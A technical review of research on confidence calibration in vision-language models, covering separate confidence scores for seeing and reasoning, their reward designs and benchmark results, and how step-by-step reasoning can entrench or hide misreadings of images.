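Models treat the same error differently depending on where it appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) used text-only tasks and placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written answer. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning reliably corrected the mistake in the user's message but often continued from it in their own answer. This gap, which the paper calls a "blind spot", averaged 64.5%. The paper traces it to training data, which contain almost no examples of a writer noticing and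 correcting an error. The models also caught some of their own natural errors once these appeared in the user's message, so in those cases they could find the error but didn't do so while writing.

A model that is told it was wrong will explain why, but the explanation may not be true. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), another text-only study, six frontier models tried to pick out the answer that a 17-year-old had written. They were then told which answer it was and explained their reasoning. A model blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, often about its own reasoning, and began 108 of them by thanking the user. The paper concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer.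 The models did not get another attempt in the same conversation, so the study does not show whether the explanations would have changed what they did next.

Experiments on people suggest a stricter test. In *Beta Oscillations and Pupil-Linked Arousal Regulate the Updating of Cognitive Models*, participants judged which way a striped pattern had rotated. When they learned that they were wrong, the cause could be a misjudged rotation or outdated assumptions about the current state of the task. The researchers varied how hard the rotation was to see. According to *Decision prioritization and causal reasoning in decision hierarchies*, confidence helps people work out the cause of such errors. Someone who was sure of what they saw has reason to suspect that the rule has changed. Relying on an outdated rule isn't quite a reasoning failure, but telling it apart from a misperception is a similar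 problem.

Researchers could give a vision-language model versions of the same problem, varying the blur of a road sign and the difficulty of the calculation separately, then ask the model whether each wrong answer came from misreading the sign or from miscalculating. They would also need to show a second model the same question, image and answer. If the second model attributed the errors equally well, the first model's reports would not require access to its own internal state.

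Kim and Moon trained Qwen3.5-9B to estimate its accuracy from five of its own unmarked answers. With degraded images, its estimates matched its particular weaknesses better than after training on other models' accuracy. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well when trained to read the same answers.

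## Training a model to state separate confidence in seeing and in reasoning

Without special training, models state their confidence poorly, and a single confidence score can't show whether the doubt concerns the picture or the reasoning. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained models to give two scores, one for their confidence in what they saw and one for their confidence in how they reasoned from it.

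### What the model writes

Xiao and colleagues define a response as the sequence

$$\tau = (z_{\text{vis}},\ c_{\text{vis}},\ z_{\text{reas}},\ c_{\text{reas}},\ y),$$

where $z_{\text{vis}}$ is a description of the picture, $c_{\text{vis}}$ is the confidence in that description, $z_{\text{reas}}$ is the reasoning, $c_{\text{reas}}$ is the confidence in the reasoning, and $y$ is the answer. For the road sign, a model might write "the sign reads 50" with a confidence of 0.9, then "25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 hours" with a confidence of 0.8, then "30 minutes".

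The prompt uses a different order, asking first for the description, reasoning and answer, then for a short analysis, and finally for both scores as whole numbers from 0 to 10. In one example, the trained model correctly judged from a bar chart that a school year had about twice as many boys as girls, and gave itself 5 for seeing and 4 for reasoning.

A model that states its visual confidence after finishing its calculation has more information to draw on than one that states it beforehand. *CALIBER* (2026), which deals with text-only models, points out that confidence stated before reasoning and confidence stated after it rest on different information and need different training targets. If a calculation gives an absurd driving time, the model might reasonably lower its visual score because it may have misread the sign. The score would then reflect the whole solution as well as the reading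 of the sign.

### The reward

Xiao and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning on 12,000 visual reasoning questions. The model writes eight responses to each question, and each response gets a reward. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. With the weights filled in, the reward is

$$R = A - 2\,(\Phi - A)^2 - 0.4\,(c_{\text{vis}} - \tilde{S})^2,$$

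where $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\Phi$ is a combination of the two confidences, and $\tilde{S}$ is a target for visual confidence.

The first term rewards right answers. The second encourages calibration by penalising the squared gap between the combined confidence $\Phi$ and the outcome. If a model is right on 70% of similar questions, the average squared gap is 0.21 when $\Phi$ is 0.7 and 0.30 when $\Phi$ is 1, so overconfidence lowers its reward. The third term pulls visual confidence towards its target.

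Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 in seeing and 0.3 in reasoning, which combine to 0.45, and the visual target is 0.7. The reward is $1 - 2(0.55)^2 - 0.4(0.2)^2 \approx 0.38$ for a right answer and $0 - 2(0.45)^2 - 0.4(0.2)^2 \approx -0.42$ for a wrong one.

Reasoning confidence has no reward term of its own and affects the reward only through $\Phi$, so training does not directly tie it to whether the reasoning was sound.

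When a response does worse than its group's average, the method also varies the penalty across the words of the visual description. It raises the penalty by up to 10% for the words the model was least certain about and lowers it by up to 10% for those it was most certain about.

### A target for seeing without labels

The ideal target for the model's confidence in seeing would be 1 for a correct description and 0 for a wrong one, but the training questions come only with answers, not with labels for the descriptions. Having Gemini 3 Pro Preview judge every description would have cost about $43,200 per training run. Xiao and colleagues instead built a substitute target from two measurements of the model's own output, which added about 11% to the training time.

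The first measures how much the description depends on the picture. They hide a random 80% of the image patches, run the model on the description it has already written, and compare its word probabilities with the original ones. With $p_t(v)$ for the probability of word $v$ at position $t$ given the full picture, and $p'_t(v)$ for the same probability given the masked one, the average difference over $T$ positions is

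$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{p'_t(v)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 if masking changes nothing.

The second is the average token entropy of the description, which is low when the model is sure of its words:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

The visual certainty score is the log-ratio of the two, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents a logarithm of zero:

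$$S = \log(D + \epsilon) - \log(H + \epsilon).$$

The table works this out for one word in four invented cases. The sign reads 50, and the model considers only 50 and 60.

| Case | 50 / 60, full picture | 50 / 60, masked picture | $D$ | $H$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct reading | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 2.43 |
| Habit of saying 60 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.06 | −2.89 |
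| Torn between the two | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.69 | −0.10 |
| Firm misreading | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 2.43 |

The model is equally sure in the clear reading and the habit, so entropy alone can't distinguish them. The effect of masking alone can't distinguish the clear reading from the torn one, because the picture matters in both. The ratio separates all three, but the firm misreading scores exactly as high as the correct reading, because the model relied on the picture and was sure of the wrong digit. The score measures reliance on the picture and certainty about the description, which often accompany correct perception but don't guarantee it.

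Using only one measurement also destabilised training. The model's word probabilities collapsed onto single choices with entropy alone and spread out uncontrollably with the masking effect alone.

To turn $S$ into a target between 0 and 1, the method subtracts the training batch's average, divides by its standard deviation to get $z$, and computes $\tilde{S} = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. A description of average certainty gets a target of 0.5, whether the batch contains blurred photographs or clear ones. A target of 0.9 requires a score 2.2 standard deviations above average, which about 1.4% of descriptions would reach if the scores followed a bell curve. The target ranks descriptions against one another and doesn't estimate how often they are right.

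To check the score, Xiao and colleagues had the untrained 4B model write 1,500 detailed captions, which Gemini judged. The score separated correct from incorrect captions with an AUROC of 0.746, better than the alternatives they tried, but a wrong caption still outscored a right one about a quarter of the time.

### Combining the two numbers

Xiao and colleagues combine the scores with the harmonic mean:

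$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}.$$

With 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning, this gives $0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45$. The ordinary average would be 0.60.

If the two scores are real probabilities, the stages succeed or fail independently, and the answer is right only when both succeed, then the scores should be multiplied, which gives $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$. The product can't exceed the lower score, which is the least the harmonic mean can be. For example, two scores of 0.8 have a harmonic mean of 0.8, but both stages would succeed only 64% of the time.

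The product can be too low when a model can guess. With four options, a model whose seeing or reasoning fails might still pick the right one a quarter of the time, which raises 0.27 to $0.27 + 0.73 \times 0.25 \approx 0.45$. The harmonic mean is also about 0.45 here, but only by coincidence.

Training can make the harmonic mean match the overall accuracy, but this distorts the separate scores. If both stages work 80% of the time and accuracy is 64%, the reward pushes $\Phi$ towards 0.64. If visual confidence stays at 0.8, reasoning confidence has to fall to about 0.53 for $\Phi$ to reach 0.64. The reasoning still works 80% of the time, so a system would be wrong to treat the 0.53 as a sign of weak reasoning.

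Xiao and colleagues compared four rules by training the 4B model with each:

| Rule | Result for 0.9 and 0.3 | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.741 | 0.145 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.752 | 0.107 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.749 | 0.121 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.45 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

They did not try the product. They reject the minimum partly because it gives the higher of the two scores no training signal.

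### Better calibration overall

The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks, most of them about mathematics, for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The middle column shows the best of the earlier training and prompting methods that Xiao and colleagues re-ran on the same models.

| Model and measure | Untrained | Best earlier method | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, accuracy | 51.6% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
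| 4B, AUROC | 0.524 | 0.694 | 0.763 |
| 4B, ECE | 0.421 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
| 8B, accuracy | 61.0% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| 8B, AUROC | 0.553 | 0.670 | 0.764 |
| 8B, ECE | 0.401 | 0.171 | 0.071 |

The best earlier method for the 4B model is RLCR, which trains a single confidence score with the same kind of squared penalty. RLCR accounts for 0.254 of the 0.323 drop in ECE from the untrained model, so most of the improvement doesn't require two scores.

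Xiao and colleagues added the other components to RLCR one at a time:

| Version of the 4B model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one confidence | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from masking only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
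| Both, with adjusted penalties | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking the model for two separate confidence scores had almost no effect by itself. Calibration improved when the visual score was trained toward its own target. Either measurement used for that target lowered ECE about as much as both together, but using both gave a better AUROC. The small adjustment to the penalties then lowered ECE further, from 0.121 to 0.098.

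Another test used DynaMath, a set of visual maths problems, with the pictures removed and the text unchanged. The trained 4B model's average confidence was 0.218 without the pictures and 0.834 with them. The figures were 0.532 and 0.937 for RLCR, and 0.698 and 0.926 for the untrained model. The training used masked pictures only to compute the target and never rewarded low confidence when a picture was missing, so this behaviour carried over from training on complete pictures. The test doesn't show how the model's confidence would change if a single digit were illegible.

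### Whether each score tracks its own kind of error

The most direct evidence about visual confidence comes from 1,000 problems for which Xiao and colleagues labelled by hand whether each response got the visual facts right. The untrained model gave high visual confidence whether or not it had them right. The trained model gave clearly lower visual confidence when it had misperceived something, but the paper only plots the two distributions and reports no AUROC or averages.

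This result supports the visual score, but general doubt about hard problems could produce it too, because models misperceive more often on those problems. Ruling this out requires checking whether visual confidence stays high when the model reads the picture correctly and then reasons badly. Xiao and colleagues did not report that comparison or check reasoning confidence against labelled reasoning errors.

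The two scores do often differ. When visual confidence was between 0.8 and 0.9, reasoning confidence ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, and when reasoning confidence was above 0.9, visual confidence ranged from 0.3 to 1.0. The paper concludes that the scores measure different sources of uncertainty. But training pulls only one of the scores towards the visual target, so they would differ even if neither tracked its own kind of error.

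A stricter test would use only wrong answers and label them with interventions like PARA's. This would remove overall difficulty as an easy explanation. If the scores mean what their names suggest, visual confidence should be lower than reasoning confidence when a better description fixes the error, and higher when better reasoning fixes it.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, ran a different test on the same trained models. They gave each model a correct description, line of reasoning and answer, all prepared with another model, and then falsified one part, for example by changing a single count in the description and nothing else. A falsified description should lower visual confidence, and a falsified step should lower reasoning confidence. They also hid each model's own description and reasoning from it while it produced its scores.

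| Measure | 4B: untrained → trained | 8B: untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in confidence when one part is false | 0.059 → 0.053 | 0.084 → 0.065 |
| Drop in confidence when the model's own text is hidden | 0.043 → −0.012 | 0.079 → −0.018 |
| ECE on MM-Vet (mixed visual skills) | 0.317 → 0.352 | 0.405 → 0.344 |
| ECE on GQA (everyday scenes) | 0.200 → 0.223 | 0.338 → 0.246 |

The first row averages over false descriptions, false steps and false answers. A falsehood lowered the trained models' confidence by only five to seven points out of 100, and false descriptions had the weakest effect. The errors were small, typically under 2% of the words, but most were detectable, since another model could pick out the falsified description in 75.5% of a sample of pairs. This is strong evidence that the visual score does not come from checking the written description against the picture.

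Hiding the text slightly raised the trained models' confidence, although the change for the 4B model could be due to chance. The scores must therefore come largely from the picture, the question and the answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could calibrate such scores by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. The last two rows fit that explanation, because calibration on two benchmarks unlike the mostly mathematical ones got worse for the 4B model and improved only moderately for the 8B model.

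The trained 4B model also wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in 57% of its responses, compared with 22% for the untrained one, but its confidence didn't systematically fall after them. In another experiment, replacing the description of the picture left the trained 4B model's confidence nearly unchanged in 82% to 90% of comparisons. This doesn't necessarily mean the model ignores the description when it states its confidence, because the researchers had asked for replacements that were also true to the picture, and confidence should stay the same when one correct description replaces another.

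### One confidence that falls with the evidence

Another approach uses a single confidence score and trains it to respond to image quality. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, found that adding noise to the decisive part of a picture sharply reduced accuracy while the model's average confidence barely changed. They rewarded a model for a larger gap in confidence between the original and the noisy picture, measuring confidence by the probabilities the model gave to its words.

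Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to stated confidence. Their method compares responses with one another, so it needs no target value for confidence. In the first comparison, a right response $i$ and a wrong response $j$ to the same question incur the penalty

$$\max\left(0,\ 0.05 - (c_i - c_j)\right),$$

which disappears once the right response has at least 0.05 more confidence. The second comparison pairs a clean picture with a damaged copy. With $c^{(0)}$ and $c^{(s)}$ for the confidence in each case, and $s$ for the severity of the damage from 0 to 1, the penalty is

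$$\max\left(0,\ c^{(s)} - c^{(0)} + m + \alpha s\right).$$

The constants $m$ and $\alpha$ set how far confidence has to fall. If $m = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, damage of severity 0.4 requires a drop of 0.13. If the model's confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the drop is only 0.05, so the penalty is 0.08.

Cui and colleagues trained three models with this method and tested them on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using clean pictures and pictures with five levels of damage such as noise, fog and compression. The table compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning.

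| Model | Average ECE | ECE, clean pictures | ECE, severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.359 → 0.311 | 0.354 → 0.303 | 0.364 → 0.320 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.329 → 0.294 | 0.319 → 0.287 | 0.342 → 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.330 → 0.284 | 0.323 → 0.270 | 0.340 → 0.294 |

Calibration improved about as much on clean pictures as on badly damaged ones, so the gain doesn't come mainly from a better response to damage. The benchmarks were also a weak test of that response. With ordinary training, the 7B model's accuracy was 63.0% on clean pictures and 61.8% on severely damaged ones, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall. Cui and colleagues don't report average confidence at each level of damage, which would show directly whether the training had the intended effect.

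The second penalty requires lower confidence even when the detail needed for the answer is still legible in the damaged picture. This may be one reason why the 7B model was worse calibrated after training on pictures with damage of severity 0.6 or above than after training on mildly damaged ones.

### Using labels for what the model saw

*DICL-Qwen3VL* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reuses the VL-Calibration recipe to check whether people on indoor building sites wear the required workwear. The two confidence scores are meant to distinguish a jacket hidden in the dark from one that is plainly visible but may not count as workwear. The target for visual confidence again comes from masking-style comparisons and entropy, so it would still be high when the model firmly misreads an image. *PDCR* (Yoo, 2026) also separates perception steps from reasoning steps without labels, but it uses the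 model's growing confidence in the right answer as a training signal to improve accuracy. The model doesn't report that confidence.

Other methods check the visual claims directly. *MMBoundary* (He, Polisetty and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to add a phrase such as "I'm uncertain about this" to each sentence. GPT-4o wrote reference solutions divided into perception and reasoning, and the reward compared the model's confidence in each sentence with whether the sentence agreed with the reference. The calibration error for individual sentences was 0.30 to 0.39 on three datasets, compared with 0.38 to 0.46 for SaySelf, an earlier method that trains one confidence for the whole response. The published error combines perception and reasoning sentences, so it doesn't show which of the two the model judged better.

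In *SAVOR*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to state one confidence for the whole answer and another for each visual claim, such as an object or a count. They checked the claims against image annotations, object tags or text recognised in the picture. A model that confidently misread 50 as 60 would be penalised if one of these sources had the right number. On a benchmark of misleading questions about which objects are present, InternVL3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.175 before any training, 0.272 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.085 after SAVOR training. Removing the confidences for visual claims raised the SAVOR figure only to 0.096. These figures all measure confidence in the whole answer, not how well the model's confidence in each visual claim matches what it saw.

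## How step-by-step reasoning changes a perception failure

Many VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. This can correct a misreading or hide one, because each new step depends on the model's own text as well as on the picture. Once a model has written "the limit is 60" about a 50 km/h sign, every later step can follow correctly from that number and the answer will still be wrong.

### How a misreading becomes a premise

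Suppose a model is unsure of the digit and gives 60 a probability of 0.55 and 50 a probability of 0.45. It writes "the sign reads 60", divides 25 by 60 and answers "25 minutes". With $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer, the probability of the whole response is

$$P(r, a \mid \text{image, question}) = P(r \mid \text{image, question}) \times P(a \mid r, \text{image, question}).$$

The first factor reflects the doubt about the digit, and is about 0.55 if the model is sure of everything else it writes. The second may be 0.99, because "25 minutes" is the only answer that fits the text. Answer probability measures only the second factor, so it now measures how well the answer follows from the reasoning. If the model had answered directly, its answer probability would have been about 0.55.

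*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a misreading that the model's reasoning doesn't reveal. Asked how many different items a picture contained, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed seven vehicles and answered "7", but there were nine. The answer matches the list, so only someone who looks at the picture can find the error.

### Confidence that comes from the text

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured how written reasoning affects confidence. It compared direct and step-by-step answers from four open models (Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3-9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL). Its main score is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). If a system discards its least confident answers first, the error rate among the rest should fall. PRR compares this drop with the drop from a perfect ranking, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than discarding at random, and a negative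 value is worse than random.

The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's results with and without step-by-step reasoning. The self-check score is the model's probability of "yes" when it is asked whether its answer was correct. Agreement is the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one.

| Dataset | Accuracy | PRR, answer probability | PRR, self-check | PRR, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
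| Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming breeds) | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (college subjects) | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| MathVista (visual maths) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Reasoning worsened all five measures that use the probabilities of the answer's tokens on all four datasets, even where it raised accuracy. The decline was mostly larger in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason. On MathVista, its average token entropy had a PRR of −0.056, compared with 0.413 for the ordinary version answering directly.

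Agreement improved on three of the four datasets, probably because each new sample starts again from the picture. In the invented example, the model would read 50 in about 45 of 100 samples, and that split would reveal its uncertainty. Agreement can't reveal a misreading that the model repeats every time. Its PRR fell by half on the pet photographs, the only purely visual task, although Welch and colleagues recommend it as a robust measure. Every measure in the table got worse on that task, so the results are least reassuring about failures to see.

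Welch and colleagues first ruled out the length of the reasoning as the cause of the rise in confidence, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence. They suspected that confidence rose because the answer already appeared in the reasoning before the model formally stated it. To test this, they took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning contained its final answer, replaced every mention of that answer in the reasoning with a placeholder, and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. The PRR of answer probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, masking random tokens did considerable damage by itself, so the evidence there is less clear.

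This test masks the answer but may leave the misreading visible. If a model has written "the sign reads 60" and "25 minutes", masking "25 minutes" leaves the 60 in place, and the model can confidently work out the same wrong answer again. The result therefore explains overconfidence better when the visual fact is itself the answer than when the misreading is an early step in a calculation.

### Losing track of the picture

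A written misreading would do less harm if the model kept checking it against the picture. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens, then falls as attention to the model's own text grows. *Remember-R1* (2026) compares two responses to the same question, and attention to the image falls more sharply late in the wrong response.

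Paying less attention to the image isn't necessarily a failure. Once a model has correctly copied the number 50 from a sign, it needs the image less, and Osaka and colleagues' blocking experiment supported this on artificial scenes. It matters more whether models get visual facts wrong as their reasoning continues.

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) stopped three reasoning models partway through their reasoning and made them answer immediately. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy rose at first as the models reasoned for longer, then fell by more than two points from its peak. Showing the models the picture again at intervals reduced this decline and, across the benchmarks and models, raised final accuracy about 1.5 points above that of ordinary reasoning.

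GPT-5 then classified the failures of one of the models, Vision-R1, and attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic. Tian and colleagues called an error recoverable if the model had given the right answer at any earlier stopping point. They report the recoverable share for perception errors as 32.35%. This is probably a share of all failures, equal to about 59% of perception errors, because they also write that most perception errors were recoverable. Lucky guesses may inflate the number, since three independent guesses among four options would include a right one 58% of the time.

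The researchers also tested perception more directly, by interrupting the model's reasoning with short claims about the picture, such as "The bus sits on a black flatbed trailer", and asking whether each was true. Half were true, so guessing scores 0.5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell towards 0.5 as its reasoning went on. After the researchers trained the model with these claims as "visual anchors", its score stayed near 0.9 throughout.

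The training adds a reward for judging the claims correctly. With $s_k = 1$ for a correct judgement at position $a_k$ in a response of length $T$, and 0 for a wrong one, the reward over 20 claims is

$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\, a_k / T}.$$

A claim at the end counts about 4.5 times as much toward the reward as one at the start. The model gets this reward only when its final answer is right, which discourages it from cutting its reasoning short just to judge the claims well.

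The score of 0.9 is weak evidence that the model perceives better in general, because it had practised this kind of test. The fall to 0.5 is ambiguous, since a model that answered "yes" to every interruption would score 0.5 even if it could still read the picture. The accuracy results are more convincing. On six benchmarks, the trained model averaged 56.0%, compared with 51.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Rewarding attention to the image instead of correct judgements gave only 51.8%, so a model can attend more to a picture without using it better.

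### Changing the picture during the reasoning

Reasoning models often write sentences such as "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether a real check follows:

1. The model reasons about a picture and reaches an answer.
2. The researchers add a sentence that begins "Wait, let me check the figure again" to the model's text. They also replace the picture with a similar one that has a different right answer, for example by changing an angle from 60° to 50°.
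3. The model processes the new picture and all the earlier text from scratch, then continues writing.

A model that checks the picture should revise its answer. For comparison, the researchers also ended the model's turn and had the user ask it to look again. They built 800 pairs of pictures, mostly from mathematics benchmarks, and tested 15 open models. The table gives accuracy on the new picture for four of these models.

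| Model | New picture, no earlier reasoning | After its own "let me check" | After a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The models could read the new pictures, but they usually followed their earlier text unless a user intervened. The versions trained to reason did worse after their own prompt. More reasoning also made the problem worse. On the MathVerse problems, the largest model's accuracy fell from 96.5% with no earlier reasoning to 58.5% with the first quarter of it, 39.0% with half and 22.5% with all of it.

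A model could notice the change and still fail to solve the problem, so accuracy doesn't show how often models noticed it. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a completely unrelated picture and used an AI judge to decide whether the model had noticed.

| Model | Noticed after its own "let me check" | Noticed after a user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.4% | 89.0% |
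| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 53.1% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 70.4% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.6% | 98.3% |

Pictures don't normally change while a model is reasoning, so it may be reasonable for a model to rely on what it has already written. The test measures whether a written check brings new visual information into the answer, not how often models correct their own misreadings of an unchanged picture. Still, the added sentence doesn't seem to be the problem, because accuracy was about the same or lower when the researchers swapped the picture at points where the models had written such a phrase themselves.

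Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to weak attention to the image. Doubling that attention raised the 8B Thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, which is good evidence that attention plays a part, but it can't be the whole explanation. In one layer of the 235B Thinking model, the attention score rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own prompt, and from 0.65 to 2.85 after a user's request. The final scores are fairly close, but accuracy was 34.1% after the model's own prompt and 85.4% after the user's request. A user's request may also lead the model to solve the problem afresh instead of justifying what it wrote. The wording and the new turn both seem to matter, because inserting the markers of a user's turn without any words raised accuracy only to 37.9%.

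### When reasoning helps a model see

Jin and colleagues compared direct and step-by-step answers from 14 models on 12 kinds of task. The table gives the average changes they report for six of those kinds.

| Task | Change in accuracy with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | −4.8 points |
| Locating a described object | −4.6 points |
| Questions that need general knowledge | −3.3 points |
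| Science | +2.9 points |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 points |
| Mathematics | +6.1 points |

Step-by-step reasoning tended to help larger models on logic and algorithm puzzles but often hurt smaller ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

Seeing remained harder than reasoning for models, even where reasoning helped. Jin and colleagues broke maths and logic problems into steps that need the picture and steps that need only text, and models scored about 20 points lower on the visual steps. They also counted how often models questioned their own work. Models questioned their reasoning most often midway through a response, but questioned their reading of the picture less and less from the start. This pattern makes sense for a model that reads the picture first and calculates afterwards, but it leaves the model little chance of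 catching a misreading late in the response.

Ding and colleagues found that reasoning helped Qwen3-VL-8B with geometry but not with small objects, and this pattern held on other datasets. Step-by-step reasoning, with a vote over five samples, raised the model's accuracy on the DynaMath problems from 39.8% to 70.6%. On BEAF questions where the model had drawn its boxes wrongly, reasoning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.9%, while more visual tokens raised it to 55.9%. For InternVL3.5-8B, more visual tokens raised accuracy on V\* from 52.9% to 69.6%, but adding step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 51.8%. Samples that reached the length limit without an answer didn't count in the vote, which may explain part of that loss.

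Reasoning helps most when the visual facts are easy to read and hard to combine. It can also improve perception if the model returns to the picture for each step. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to mark the objects it reasons about with a point or box in the image. The trained model did better on two counting and four spatial benchmarks than both the original model and one that reasoned without marks. On the spatial tasks, it matched and sometimes beat the 27B version. The training also taught the model to locate objects, so the gain may come partly from better perception rather than only from checking the picture at each step.

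The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps a model notice that something is missing. When Jin and colleagues hid key details under mosaics, models expressed more doubt about the picture but still rarely declined to answer. In one example, OpenAI's o3, which can crop and enlarge images while it reasons, zoomed in on the hidden area and then declined to answer. In TRAPSBench, reasoning made one model abstain more and another less.

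*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested whether models can tell which of their inputs they depend on. On a maximum-flow problem, where the task is to find how much can pass through a network, thinking reduced the rate of false claims that an input was sufficient from 42.6% to 38.6%. On mm-IMDb, a dataset of film posters and plot summaries, the thinking models called only 24.1% of incomplete inputs insufficient, although restoring the missing part changed 78.4% of their answers.

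In the clearest successes, the model gets new information from the picture by enlarging it, marking it or looking again when asked. Writing "let me check" often adds text but no new information from the picture.

### Tracing an error back through the reasoning

When a model reasons step by step from a misreading, its logic can be sound and its answer can have a high probability. Tian and colleagues examined 500 failures by hand and found more than one type of error in fewer than 20, so a misreading seldom came with a visible slip in logic. Without such a slip, a judge who sees only the text would have nothing to object to.

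A judge who also sees the picture can find the misreading but may still misidentify its cause. If the model answers correctly when stopped early and later writes a wrong visual fact, it probably had the right information at first. That is closer to a failure to use visual information than a failure to perceive it, although it would be a perception failure under GPT-5's categories in Tian and colleagues' study. A label based on the model's answer without reasoning may also be wrong for its answer with reasoning, because reasoning can correct one error and introduce another.

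The best place to look for doubt about the picture is where the model first writes down what it sees. In the road sign example, the model gives "60" a probability of 0.55 in "the sign reads 60", but gives "25 minutes" a probability of 0.99. Researchers can also change the 60 to 50 in the text and let the model continue. If it then answers "30 minutes", the misreading caused the error and the rest of the reasoning was sound.

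Where a probe is placed matters for the same reason. Later text normally can't affect visual tokens, so a probe on them, like Vo and colleagues' probe for recognition, would give the same result before and after the reasoning. A probe on the answer tokens could register commitment to the reasoning text as confidence in the picture.

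## Choosing between abstaining, asking for a better input and thinking longer

When a model's answer is doubtful, a system can decline to answer, ask for a better input, or let the model reason for longer. The chance of error is enough to decide whether to give the answer as it stands, but you can't tell from it whether a better input or longer reasoning would help.

### Two answers with the same chance of being right

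Suppose a model must read a road sign correctly and then reason correctly to get the right answer, and the two stages succeed or fail independently. The chance of a right answer is then the chance of a correct reading multiplied by the chance of correct reasoning. In case A the sign is blurred but the calculation is easy, and in case B the sign is clear but the calculation is hard. A new photograph would raise the chance of a correct reading to 0.95, and longer thinking would raise the chance of correct reasoning to 0.95.

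| | Reading | Reasoning | Right answer now | After a new photograph | After longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.855 | 0.57 |
| Case B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.855 |

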